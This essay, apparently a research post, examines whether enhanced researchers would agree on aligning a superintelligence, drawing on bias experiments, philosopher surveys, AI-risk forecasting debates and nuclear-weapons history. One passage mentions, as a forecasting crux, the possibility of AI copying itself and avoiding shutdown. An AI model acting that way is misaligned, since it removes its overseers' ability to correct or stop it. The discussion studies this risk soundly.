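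The original claim that better reasoners are more partisan is therefore doubtful, but the replications don't show that better reasoners avoid bias. In the largest replication, numerate people got more answers right but still favoured their own side as much as other people did. Two camps of augmented researchers could likewise become more accurate and still disagree as much as before.

That distance would have to shrink eventually, because someone who reads a table correctly 99% of the time, whichever answer is correct, can show almost no bias. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) made the problem easier. They showed British participants a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. Adding the percentages to the table, so that participants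 had little to do except compare them, reduced it substantially.

Baker, Patel and colleagues had less success in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (2020). They chose numbers that made the right answer more obvious, but people still had to work out the proportions themselves, and most of the bias remained. So making a problem easier seems to reduce bias when it removes the step where people go wrong.

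The best reason to expect enhancement to reduce bias is probably that it would make any given problem easier for the person solving it. But augmented researchers would still find their work hard. Yudkowsky and Soares expect alignment to take them years or decades, and for most of that time they would be at the limit of their ability, where what they hoped was true could easily influence their conclusions.

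Ability may matter more when people choose which evidence to look at. Dolan (2026), in *Conservatives and liberals tend to engage in different evidence-gathering strategies*, describes research in which people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to ask for full statistics instead of single figures. Ballarini and Sloman also found that numerate people did better when the experimenters made them weigh competing interpretations of the data. A research institute could require its staff to weigh interpretations this way, enhanced or not.

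### Seeing one's own biases

Skill at solving problems isn't enough to catch yourself rationalising, because you first have to suspect that you might be doing it. Most people think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, examined whether more able people have a smaller blind spot.

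The researchers described several well-known biases to undergraduates and asked how likely they, and other people, were to fall for each. One was anchoring, where an irrelevant number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. The researchers compared the answers with the students' cognitive ability, thinking style and performance on problems designed to trigger the biases. More able students had blind spots at least as large as other students', and if anything slightly larger. Students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves.

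West and colleagues say that people with more ability show less of most biases, as a LessWrong comment on *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out. A magazine article about the research had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, that clever people are more biased. A very able person who claims to be less biased than average may often be right. But she may have learned from many successes to trust her own judgement, and so go on believing the claim in cases where ability gives no protection.

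The more important result for the enhancement plan may be that people without a blind spot did no better. Someone can accept that she is prone to anchoring and still anchor. Augmented researchers would therefore need both humility and outside checks, such as colleagues who don't know which answer the team is hoping for. These checks help only if the researchers submit to them, and researchers who are sure of their own objectivity have little reason to do so.

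Professional philosophers are a harder test because they are able people with long training in this kind of self-examination. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested several hundred of them, along with academics from other fields.

In one of their problems, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander has to push a man into its path. People who consider the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly than people who consider the switch first. The order is irrelevant to which actions are right or wrong, so it shouldn't affect their answer.

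Another problem concerned a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody but otherwise saves nobody. People usually prefer the certain option when they read that it will save 200 people, but prefer the gamble when they read that 400 will die under the certain option, although the outcomes are identical.

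The philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller for participants who were familiar with the problems, had held a stable opinion about them beforehand, or claimed expertise in them.

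A short pause in a survey isn't the same as years of reflection, but many of the philosophers had already spent years on these problems. It would be surprising if intelligence alone achieved what their training had not.

This matters most for agreement about values, where no experiment will correct a mistaken judgement. Two equally able and honest researchers might read the same arguments in a different order and reach different conclusions about what a superintelligence should do, without knowing why. The institute could detect the effect across a group by assigning the reading order at random. If 60% of the researchers who read the case for a proposal first end up supporting it, and only 45% of those who read the objections first do, then the order is affecting many of them. The researchers would have to accept that some of their considered convictions depended on which arguments they happened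 to read first.

### Cooperation between people who want different things

Even if researchers can't be relied on to agree, they might still cooperate. Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more, so two selfish players who meet once will both defect and get $1 each when they could have had $3.

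Repeating the game can make cooperation the selfish choice. Suppose that after every round there is a 75% chance of another, so the game lasts four rounds on average. If both players cooperate throughout, each can expect 4 × $3 = $12. Now suppose one player will cooperate until the other defects and will then defect for good. A player who defects from the start against this strategy gets $5 in the first round and $1 in each later round. With three later rounds on average, the expected total is $8. But if the chance of another round is only 25%, cooperating earns $4 on average and defecting about $5.33, so defecting is again the selfish choice.

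Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos used games like this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave participants at the University of Warwick an intelligence test made of visual puzzles, then invited them back another day to play for money. They put the higher scorers in one group and the lower scorers in another without telling them why, and each person played many repeated games against others in the same group.

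Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the higher scorers cooperated more and the lower scorers less. Proto and colleagues attribute this to how well the players weighed a small gain now against a larger loss later. The difference was large when the game involved that trade-off. When the researchers reduced the chance of another round, the higher scorers lost most of their advantage.

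They also sorted people by personality. Groups of agreeable or conscientious people cooperated more at first, but the effect wore off. This is weak evidence that selecting kind people may not secure lasting cooperation, though it is much easier to score high on a personality questionnaire than to spend a career helping others.

Most of this is encouraging for a team of able people whose interests partly conflict. Researchers who want different things from a superintelligence would still have years of small exchanges, such as sharing data, reviewing each other's designs and admitting mistakes. Anyone who cheated would lose the others' help, and able people should foresee this, so they could work together well without liking each other or agreeing about values.

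The final decision is different because whoever controls the first superintelligence may never need the others again, so the threat of losing their help would no longer be a deterrent. In the game above, suppose that in one round defecting against a cooperator pays $20 instead of $5. With the same 75% chance of another round, defecting is now worth $23 and cooperating is still worth $12. Selfish players with the foresight that kept the higher scorers cooperating would defect in that round. If they expected it to come, they might stop trusting each other well before it did.

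An institution could change those payoffs by enforcing the promise, suggested earlier, not to switch on a superintelligence while a substantial group objects. It would have to do this early, while everyone still expected to need the others.

A team whose members cooperate with each other can still harm outsiders. Two companies that secretly agree to keep prices high are cooperating in this sense, and their customers pay more as a result. The higher scorers in Proto and colleagues' study were paid from the experimenters' budget, so the study can't show how they would have treated outsiders who stood to lose.

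### From these participants to augmented researchers

The participants in these experiments were mostly well within the ordinary range of ability. In the study by Kahan and colleagues, the most numerate group got at least seven of the nine problems right, a score that about one American in ten reaches. Proto and colleagues' higher scorers were the top half of a university sample. The plan calls for people smarter than Einstein, so applying these results to them means extrapolating far beyond the data.

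The participants also had little reason to try hard. Yu and Opfer paid $1 for about ten minutes' work, and Gustafsson and colleagues paid £1.50. People may not check a table as carefully for that as they would if their lives depended on it. Higher stakes could also make bias worse, because a researcher who has spent 20 years on a design has far more to lose from an unwelcome result than someone reading about a skin cream.

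Participants in Stagnaro and colleagues' study worked alone for about 11 minutes. Augmented researchers would have years and could argue with colleagues, so the month-long debates that some forecasters have held are a closer comparison.

The main weakness of these experiments, which the correlational studies share, is that nearly all of them compare different people, who differ in education and friends as well as ability. Enhancement would change one person's ability and leave her past as it was. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, came closer to testing this by training people in arithmetic, and found that their judgements about risk became more consistent. That is encouraging, but people can judge risks consistently and still treat unwelcome evidence unfairly, and arithmetic is a small part of intelligence.

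If brain implants ever work, researchers could run the proper test by giving volunteers tables like Kahan's before and after the operation, with welcome and unwelcome answers assigned at random. Reprogenetics doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison, because a child whose parents chose her genes is enhanced from the start. The closest substitute would be to compare her with her siblings.

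## Surveys and structured debates: do the best informed people agree?

Most of the people in those experiments worked alone for a few minutes. Philosophers argue about values for their whole careers, and some forecasters and AI experts have spent weeks or months debating whether AI will wipe out humanity. None of these people is augmented, but their debates are much more like the ones a team of alignment researchers would have.

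### Philosophers on values

In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), Bourget and Chalmers report on a survey they ran in late 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 (23%) completed at least 50 questions. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to reply, but correcting for this changed few results by more than three percentage points.

The question closest to choosing a superintelligence's goal was about normative ethics, the theory of what makes actions right or wrong. Consequentialists think only outcomes matter. Deontologists think some actions are wrong even when they have the best outcome, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 37% of the 1,741 people who answered accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism.

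Some of the philosophers chose more than one theory. Only 25% chose virtue ethics alone, 21% consequentialism alone and 20% deontology alone. If you picked two of the philosophers at random, there would be about a 15% chance that both had chosen the same one of these three theories alone.

Most philosophers in the same survey think there are moral facts to agree on, with 62% favouring moral realism and 26% rejecting it. That belief was one of the better reasons to expect augmented researchers to converge, but it hasn't led philosophers to the same theory of what the facts are.

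Several other questions bear directly on enhancement or on what a superintelligence should do.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | 64% | 19% |
| Would you survive if a digital emulation replaced your brain? | 27% | 54% |
| Would you enter a machine that gave you any experiences you liked? | 13% | 77% |
| Would you choose to be immortal? | 45% | 41% |
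| Are some fish conscious? | 65% | 15% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | 39% | 27% |

The second row shows that most of these philosophers think people who volunteered to be uploaded would die, which raises a problem for plans to enhance researchers that way. The last two rows are relevant to the earlier question of whose wishes a procedure like CEV should combine.

Philosophers agree more about some practical matters than about theory. In the survey, 82% thought first-trimester abortion was permissible and 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible. People with different theories can evidently agree on practical questions, which is encouraging if augmented researchers only have to agree on a few things a superintelligence must never do. But some of this agreement may come from the politics of university departments, since the respondents also preferred socialism to capitalism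 by 53% to 30%.

There is little sign that ethicists are less divided than other philosophers about eating meat, as they should be if expertise produced agreement. Bourget and Chalmers found that 45% of all respondents favoured vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 49% of specialists in normative ethics. They also cite an earlier survey by Schwitzgebel and colleagues that found a larger difference. In that survey, 60% of ethicists rated eating meat negatively, compared with 45% of other philosophers, but this still left 40% of ethicists who did not.

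Agreement hasn't grown much over time either. Bourget and Chalmers had asked 30 of the same questions in 2009. Among people who answered both surveys, most answers gained or lost less than two percentage points in 11 years. The biggest change was a 5.9-point gain for not pulling the switch in the trolley problem. These are net figures, so more people may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but changes that cancel out don't bring the group closer to agreement.

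Philosophy departments as a whole changed somewhat more than individual philosophers did, largely because of younger philosophers who hadn't taken the first survey. Some answers moved towards the majority view and others towards a minority view, so the profession was not generally converging. A team that had to settle a dispute among its current members couldn't rely on new members to change the balance of opinion.

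However, the disagreements don't sort people into clear camps. Bourget and Chalmers looked for dimensions that would account for people's answers to many questions at once, as the left-right axis does in politics. The strongest one explained only 12% of the variation. A team that disagreed in this way would be less likely to split into two factions, because allies on one question would often be opponents on the next. This would no longer protect the team if a single question, such as whether to switch on a superintelligence, came to matter more than all the others.

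Of the philosophers asked, 70% thought that two people with the same evidence could rationally disagree. In their report on the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) found that philosophers often misjudged how opinion was divided in their profession. Aumann's theorem assumes that people know each other's opinions, so it may not apply to philosophers.

### Do ethicists behave better?

Even if augmented researchers agreed about ethics, they would still have to act on their shared views. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments on eight kinds of behaviour, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and giving to charity. They relied mostly on self-reports but checked some directly. The ethicists did not do clearly better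 on any of the eight.

One direct check measured how often professors answered e-mails from students. BioEdge (2025) reports that ethicists answered 62% and non-philosophers 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of student e-mails answered only 64% of the ones in the study. *The Behavior of Ethicists*, by Schwitzgebel and Rust, reports that ethicists were no more likely than other professors to live up to the principles they expressed.

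Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, think this casts some doubt on whether explicit reasoning has much power over behavior. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because ethicists have studied morality more than other professors but are not obviously more intelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares could take some comfort from these results. They expect augmented people only to remain as decent as they were before, and a career of clever arguments about right and wrong doesn't seem to make ethicists behave worse. The results are less reassuring about whether researchers would keep their promises. A researcher might sincerely believe that nobody should switch on a superintelligence while a substantial group objects, and still switch one on. The stakes would be far higher than with an e-mail, but the temptation to break the promise would be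 far greater too.

### A tournament about human extinction

Questions about the danger from AI have true answers, so we might expect argument to work better on them than on ethics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes an attempt to find out. In the tournament, 169 people spent four months in 2022 forecasting the chances of various catastrophes. Some were experts on those risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate short-term predictions.

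The participants deliberated in four stages. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Persuading others with a misleading argument would therefore have been a poor strategy, since it would have made their forecasts less accurate.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the organisers also used team competition and cash prizes, and that the experts and superforecasters should have been able to converge on good predictions. They mostly didn't. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the experts thought human extinction from AI this century was much more likely than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much. But the groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

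The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. An outsider therefore couldn't use their track records to decide which group to trust about extinction.

### Eight weeks on one question

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that the deadlock may have persisted because participants had too little time to absorb the arguments about AI and extinction. Many had probably never encountered these arguments before, and they had only a couple of months to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions.

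The institute's next project tested this. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse so severe that the world's economy or population would stay tiny for at least a million years. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other online and in video calls. In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree.

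The table gives the median for each group.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 AI experts | 11 AI experts |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
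| Chance of extinction or other very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

These estimates date from just after the release of GPT-4, and AI has improved a lot since. They are now useful as a record of how much debate changed people's views, not as a guide to the danger.

The debate didn't move participants far. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a typical sceptic would have needed evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. The concerned group lowered its estimate by five percentage points, but many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were giving AI risk more attention.

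Alexander's explanation doesn't fit these results very well. The sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on a single subject, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. People can summarise an argument without fully appreciating its strength, but the quality of these summaries suggests that more explanation would not have closed the gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who strongly disagreed, so we can't infer from the project how common such disagreement is. They found the concerned participants through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. People who belong to a community with a known position on AI may be harder to persuade than researchers who start out undecided.

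The gap in probabilities matters less if both sides would do the same thing. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. If an institute refused to switch on any superintelligence with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, researchers who put the risk at 2% and at 25% would reach the same decision. But the typical sceptic's estimate in this project was 0.12%, well below that limit, and the typical concerned participant's was far above it.

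### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. They illustrate a fairly good crux with a concerned participant who begins at 25%. There is a 20% chance that the answer will reassure her, lowering her estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it won't, raising her estimate to 29.7%. The average weighted by these chances is still 25%, so she can expect to change her mind without knowing in advance which way.

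A crux helps to end a disagreement only if resolving it brings the two people closer together. One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, while years of further progress without one would make the concerned group worry less.

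Even this question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If the participants could find more questions this good, and each closed 5% of the remaining gap, they would need 30 to get within five points of each other.

The two groups were also uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. An experiment that answered one group's biggest question might not change the other group's estimates. A research institute could therefore ask both groups, before running an experiment, how each possible result would change their estimates.

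Much of the remaining disagreement was about the longer term. The groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Evidence will probably settle the question of timing eventually. But no one would survive to observe human extinction, so researchers would have to judge how hard it would be to cause from weaker systems and from theory, and they might disagree about how informative either is.

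Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the dispute to worldviews that had little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make sudden human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, and neither group had made a mistake that the other could simply point out. Carol and Dan, in the earlier example, also began with different priors and would have needed a great many test results to overcome them.

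The groups also disagreed about how to reason. The concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted demonstrations. This disagreement may be the most serious problem for the enhancement plan. Its supporters think nobody can safely learn to align a superintelligence by trial and error, so at some point augmented researchers would have to act on a theoretical argument. Researchers who shared the sceptics' attitude might understand every step of that argument and still not trust its conclusion.

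Professional alignment researchers disagree about similar things, as Geoffrey Irving and Yudkowsky do about the AI companies' plans. People can study the problem for years and still disagree about how hard it is, though two people's opinions aren't enough to tell how the whole field divides.

Social influence may help sustain some of these disagreements. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably sensible, because people whose reasoning you trust have probably learned something when they change their minds. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group's view can stay the same even when several members privately doubt it. An institute could reduce this problem by collecting its researchers' estimates anonymously before they discuss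 them.

### Would greater ability make the difference?

Supporters of enhancement can reasonably reply that none of these people is augmented, and that the plan is based on the claim that people at present levels of ability can't settle such questions. If that claim is true, we should expect today's best philosophers and forecasters to keep disagreeing.

Greater ability could plausibly also help. Suppose an argument has ten steps, all of which must be right. If a researcher gets each step right 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the whole argument will be right only 35% of the time, so sceptics would be wise to distrust it. At 99% per step, the argument's chance of being right rises to 90%. Researchers who reasoned this reliably could show it on problems with checkable answers, which would give sceptical colleagues a reason to trust their theoretical arguments.

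This would help much more with facts than with values. Nobody can check whether a researcher has chosen the right moral theory, so she can't build a track record on values as she can with forecasts. It also wouldn't settle which historical precedents to start from when thinking about AI, though a record of good forecasts might show whose starting points tended to work.

But the reply needs independent support, because otherwise every failure to agree would count in its favour. The most useful evidence would be that more skilled people already agree more, even among ordinary people. Researchers could rank the tournament's participants by accuracy and check whether the most accurate gave more similar estimates of the risk from AI.

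Superforecasters might agree because they share habits, such as assuming that the world changes slowly, rather than because those habits lead to the truth. A better test of whether skill produces agreement would compare the gap between the best superforecasters and the best AI experts with the gap between the least accurate members of each group. If the gap was much smaller between the best members, that would suggest that skill overcomes differences in background.

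The tournament is gradually producing the data to answer this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes, and that one aim is to explore how short-term forecasting skill relates to estimates of long-term risk. The two groups were equally accurate, so the huge difference between their risk estimates was not simply a difference in short-term skill. But this doesn't show whether the best forecasters in the two groups agree more closely than the rest.

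The surveys of philosophers provide little support for the reply. Ethicists agreed about eating meat hardly more than other philosophers did, and the profession as a whole was not much closer to agreement 11 years later. Neither comparison measures ability, though. Nearly everyone in these surveys and debates was probably well above average in ability, and its effect is hard to detect in a group where it varies so little.

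Agreement might also appear only above some threshold of ability. If no student in a class can follow a proof, the best students may be as divided about it as the worst, but they might all soon agree if they were a little better at mathematics. If alignment is like this, we could infer very little from the absence of a trend today. But then the claim would be almost impossible to test before anyone had been enhanced, and governments would have to maintain a halt for decades based on it.

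The first augmented people could provide a better test by repeating the adversarial collaboration on a question that still divided experts, with ordinary researchers of similar backgrounds doing the same for comparison. If the augmented groups came much closer to agreement, and their shared forecasts then proved accurate, that would be good evidence for the plan. If they understood each other perfectly but still disagreed as much as the sceptics and the concerned participants did, Yudkowsky's advice to augment further would be much harder to accept.

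## Historical cases: brilliant scientists on dangerous projects

The philosophers and forecasters in those studies only had to state their opinions, but the scientists who built the first nuclear weapons had to advise governments on what to do with them, and a few acted on their own. They are also the closest historical match for augmented researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein and von Neumann to show how clever such researchers would have to be, and both men took strong positions on nuclear weapons. None of these scientists was enhanced, and the plan calls for people smarter than the best of them. Still, it would be a good sign for the plan if people near that level had agreed about a dangerous technology.

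### A secret ballot in Chicago

By the summer of 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had almost succeeded. Germany had surrendered in May, so the remaining question was what to do about Japan. The physicist Arthur Compton asked Farrington Daniels, director of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, to find out what the staff thought. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), 150 of about 250 scientists answered. Each chose one option from a numbered list, and Daniels sent Compton the totals in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945).

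| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a prompt surrender at the least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
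| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Officials who wanted to drop the bomb could have cited the 87% who chose an option that allowed full use in the end, and opponents could have cited the 85% who rejected simply using it in the most effective way. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also vague. It could mean bombing an isolated naval base or a city, so the people who voted for it didn't necessarily agree. Augmented researchers could have the same problem if they voted on whether a design was "safe enough".

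Daniels didn't ask for reasons, but two documents from the previous month give some. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), seven of the laboratory's scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. They predicted that it would horrify other countries and might destroy any chance of an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. The scientists preferred to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They added that even someone who thought an agreement was impossible should want to delay, because revealing the bomb would start an arms race before America had built up a large stockpile.

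Five days later, Compton and three other leading physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, gave the government the opposite advice. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*). They admitted that their colleagues were not unanimous.

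Both groups wanted good international relations after the war. They disagreed mainly about facts, such as whether bombing a city would make a lasting peace more or less likely. Compton and colleagues also noticed a difference in aims. Some scientists mostly wanted to outlaw this weapon, while others cared more about preventing war in general.

Later events settled only some of the factual questions. Franck and colleagues thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome America's lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But nobody could go back and try a demonstration. Japan surrendered within a week of the Soviet declaration of war and the bombing of Nagasaki, and historians still argue about whether the atomic bombs or the declaration mattered more. Researchers deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence would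 also see the result of only one choice.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test started a fierce argument over the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to make an all-out effort to build one. Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October 1949, with Oppenheimer as chairman.

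The members agreed that if scientists made a concerted effort, the chance of producing the weapon within five years was better than even. They also warned that theory couldn't settle whether a design would work, because only a full test would be convincing. All eight opposed an all-out programme.

The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six wanted it to renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought the Super might become a weapon of genocide, and that even if the Soviet Union built one, America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted renunciation to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge, and thought existing instruments would probably detect anyone who broke it by testing a bomb.

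By then other scientists had been campaigning for the Super for weeks. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, both physicists at Berkeley, went to Washington and told the influential senator Brien McMahon that for the first time they feared America might lose a war. The physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that the country's situation would be "hopeless" if the Soviet Union demonstrated a Super first. The commission voted 3 to 2 against the weapon in November, but the military chiefs supported it, and President Truman announced on January 31, 1950 that the United States would try to build it.

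An exchange between two of the commissioners, Lewis Strauss and the physicist Henry Smyth, clearly separates facts from values. Strauss asked whether the Soviet Union could probably build a Super and whether it was reasonable to assume that the Soviets might try, and Smyth wrote "yes" to both. When Strauss asked whether America could afford not to have one, Smyth answered, "I don't know," and asked whether America could afford the international situation that it was helping to create. They agreed on the facts that Strauss thought were decisive but still disagreed about what to do.

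Galison and Bernstein warn against dividing these scientists into two fixed camps, because most of the important ones changed sides. Fermi supported work on the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and called it evil in 1949. On the Saturday of the committee's meeting he still thought scientists had to explore it, but he signed the condemnation on Sunday. Oppenheimer wrote on October 21 that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", then helped write the majority's opinion against it nine days later. He credited James Conant, the president of Harvard, with changing his mind, and later suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

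It is partly reassuring that Oppenheimer and Fermi changed their positions, since people who change sides are less likely to form lasting factions. But it also suggests that the committee's agreement was fragile. They changed their positions after talking to forceful colleagues, although nobody discovered anything important about fusion that weekend. A committee with different members might have reached a different verdict. An institute of augmented researchers could reach near-unanimity in the same way, and an outsider might think the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

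The committee's advice may well have been right. Herbert York, the first director of the rival weapons laboratory that Teller had lobbied for, later defended the advice in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. If York was right, the best advisers available were nearly unanimous, gave good advice, and still lost to an energetic minority with political allies.

### Einstein and von Neumann

Albert Einstein and John von Neumann had both left Europe for America, and they were colleagues at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for two decades. Both expected a world of competing nuclear powers to be extremely dangerous, but they drew almost opposite conclusions from this.

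Einstein began calling for a world government soon after Hiroshima. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found it and hand over their military power to it. He thought it should also receive the secret of the bomb, rather than any one country. Von Neumann supported preventive war, meaning an American attack on the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces. He also supported the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein quote Oppenheimer's recollection of him saying, "I don't think any weapon can be too large."

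Einstein and von Neumann probably disagreed about both facts and values. Einstein's proposal made sense only if Soviet leaders might accept a world government, and von Neumann's only if a later war was so likely that starting one early would save lives. But two people could agree on these probabilities and still disagree about whether it was right to kill a great many people to prevent a war that might never happen.

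Neither Einstein nor von Neumann was an expert on Soviet politics, so it would be unfair to treat their disagreement as a test of what they were best at. Compton and colleagues had admitted in 1945 that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political problems raised by the bomb. The two men would have had much less trouble agreeing about a proof. The enhancement plan needs people who are good at something like mathematics, but it may also leave them with political decisions about who controls a superintelligence, and its two model geniuses have a discouraging record on political questions.

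### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos at 18. In late 1944, just after he turned 19, he began giving the Soviet Union secret information about the plutonium bomb, including the implosion method that would set it off. He explained in the 1990s that he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons, especially if a postwar depression made the United States more aggressive.

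Hall's aims were less unusual than his methods. Conant and the government's chief scientific organiser, Vannevar Bush, also hoped to avoid a nuclear arms race. Like the physicist Niels Bohr, they urged their superiors to approach the Soviets during the war. Compton and colleagues recommended telling Russia, France and China that the bomb might soon be ready. All of them worked through the government, which mostly ignored them, whereas Hall made his own decision, which couldn't be reversed.

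Hall's good intentions therefore didn't protect the project. He hoped to make the world safer by helping to arm Stalin, and he may have been wrong that it would, though a second nuclear power may have discouraged the first from using its weapons again. Either way, his colleagues had no chance to argue with him, and one person acting alone was enough to override everyone who wanted to keep the secret. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, was independently passing similar information to the Soviets, so stopping Hall would not have kept it secret.

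An augmented researcher in Hall's position might copy the plans for an aligned superintelligence and send them to a rival government because she sincerely feared what her own government would do with a monopoly. Screening for selfishness or cruelty would probably not have identified her.

### Why the bomb project held together

The Manhattan Project worked. According to Galison and Bernstein, almost no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, and even after it few opposed using the bomb on Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany wasn't going to have a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him.

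Most of the people who objected used lawful means. Franck's committee sent its report to the government. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard collected 69 other signatures in Chicago for *A Petition to the President of the United States*. The Atomic Heritage Foundation records another 67 signatures at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and says that Truman never saw the petition before Hiroshima. None of this led to mass resignations or sabotage. Fermi and the physicist Hans Bethe had opposed the hydrogen bomb, but both did some work on it after Truman decided in favour of it.

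This is good evidence that very able people can disagree deeply about a dangerous technology and still finish a difficult project together. It suggests that augmented researchers could work together productively for years without sharing all their values.

However, the Manhattan Project had advantages that the enhancement plan might lack. Fear of Germany gave the scientists a common purpose, and serious objections began to spread only once the bomb was nearly ready and that fear had gone. Alignment researchers might likewise stay united through the technical work, then divide over what a superintelligence should do. Almost all the Manhattan Project scientists also accepted the government's right to make the final decision. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't said who would have that authority over augmented researchers, or why people much cleverer than their supervisors would respect it.

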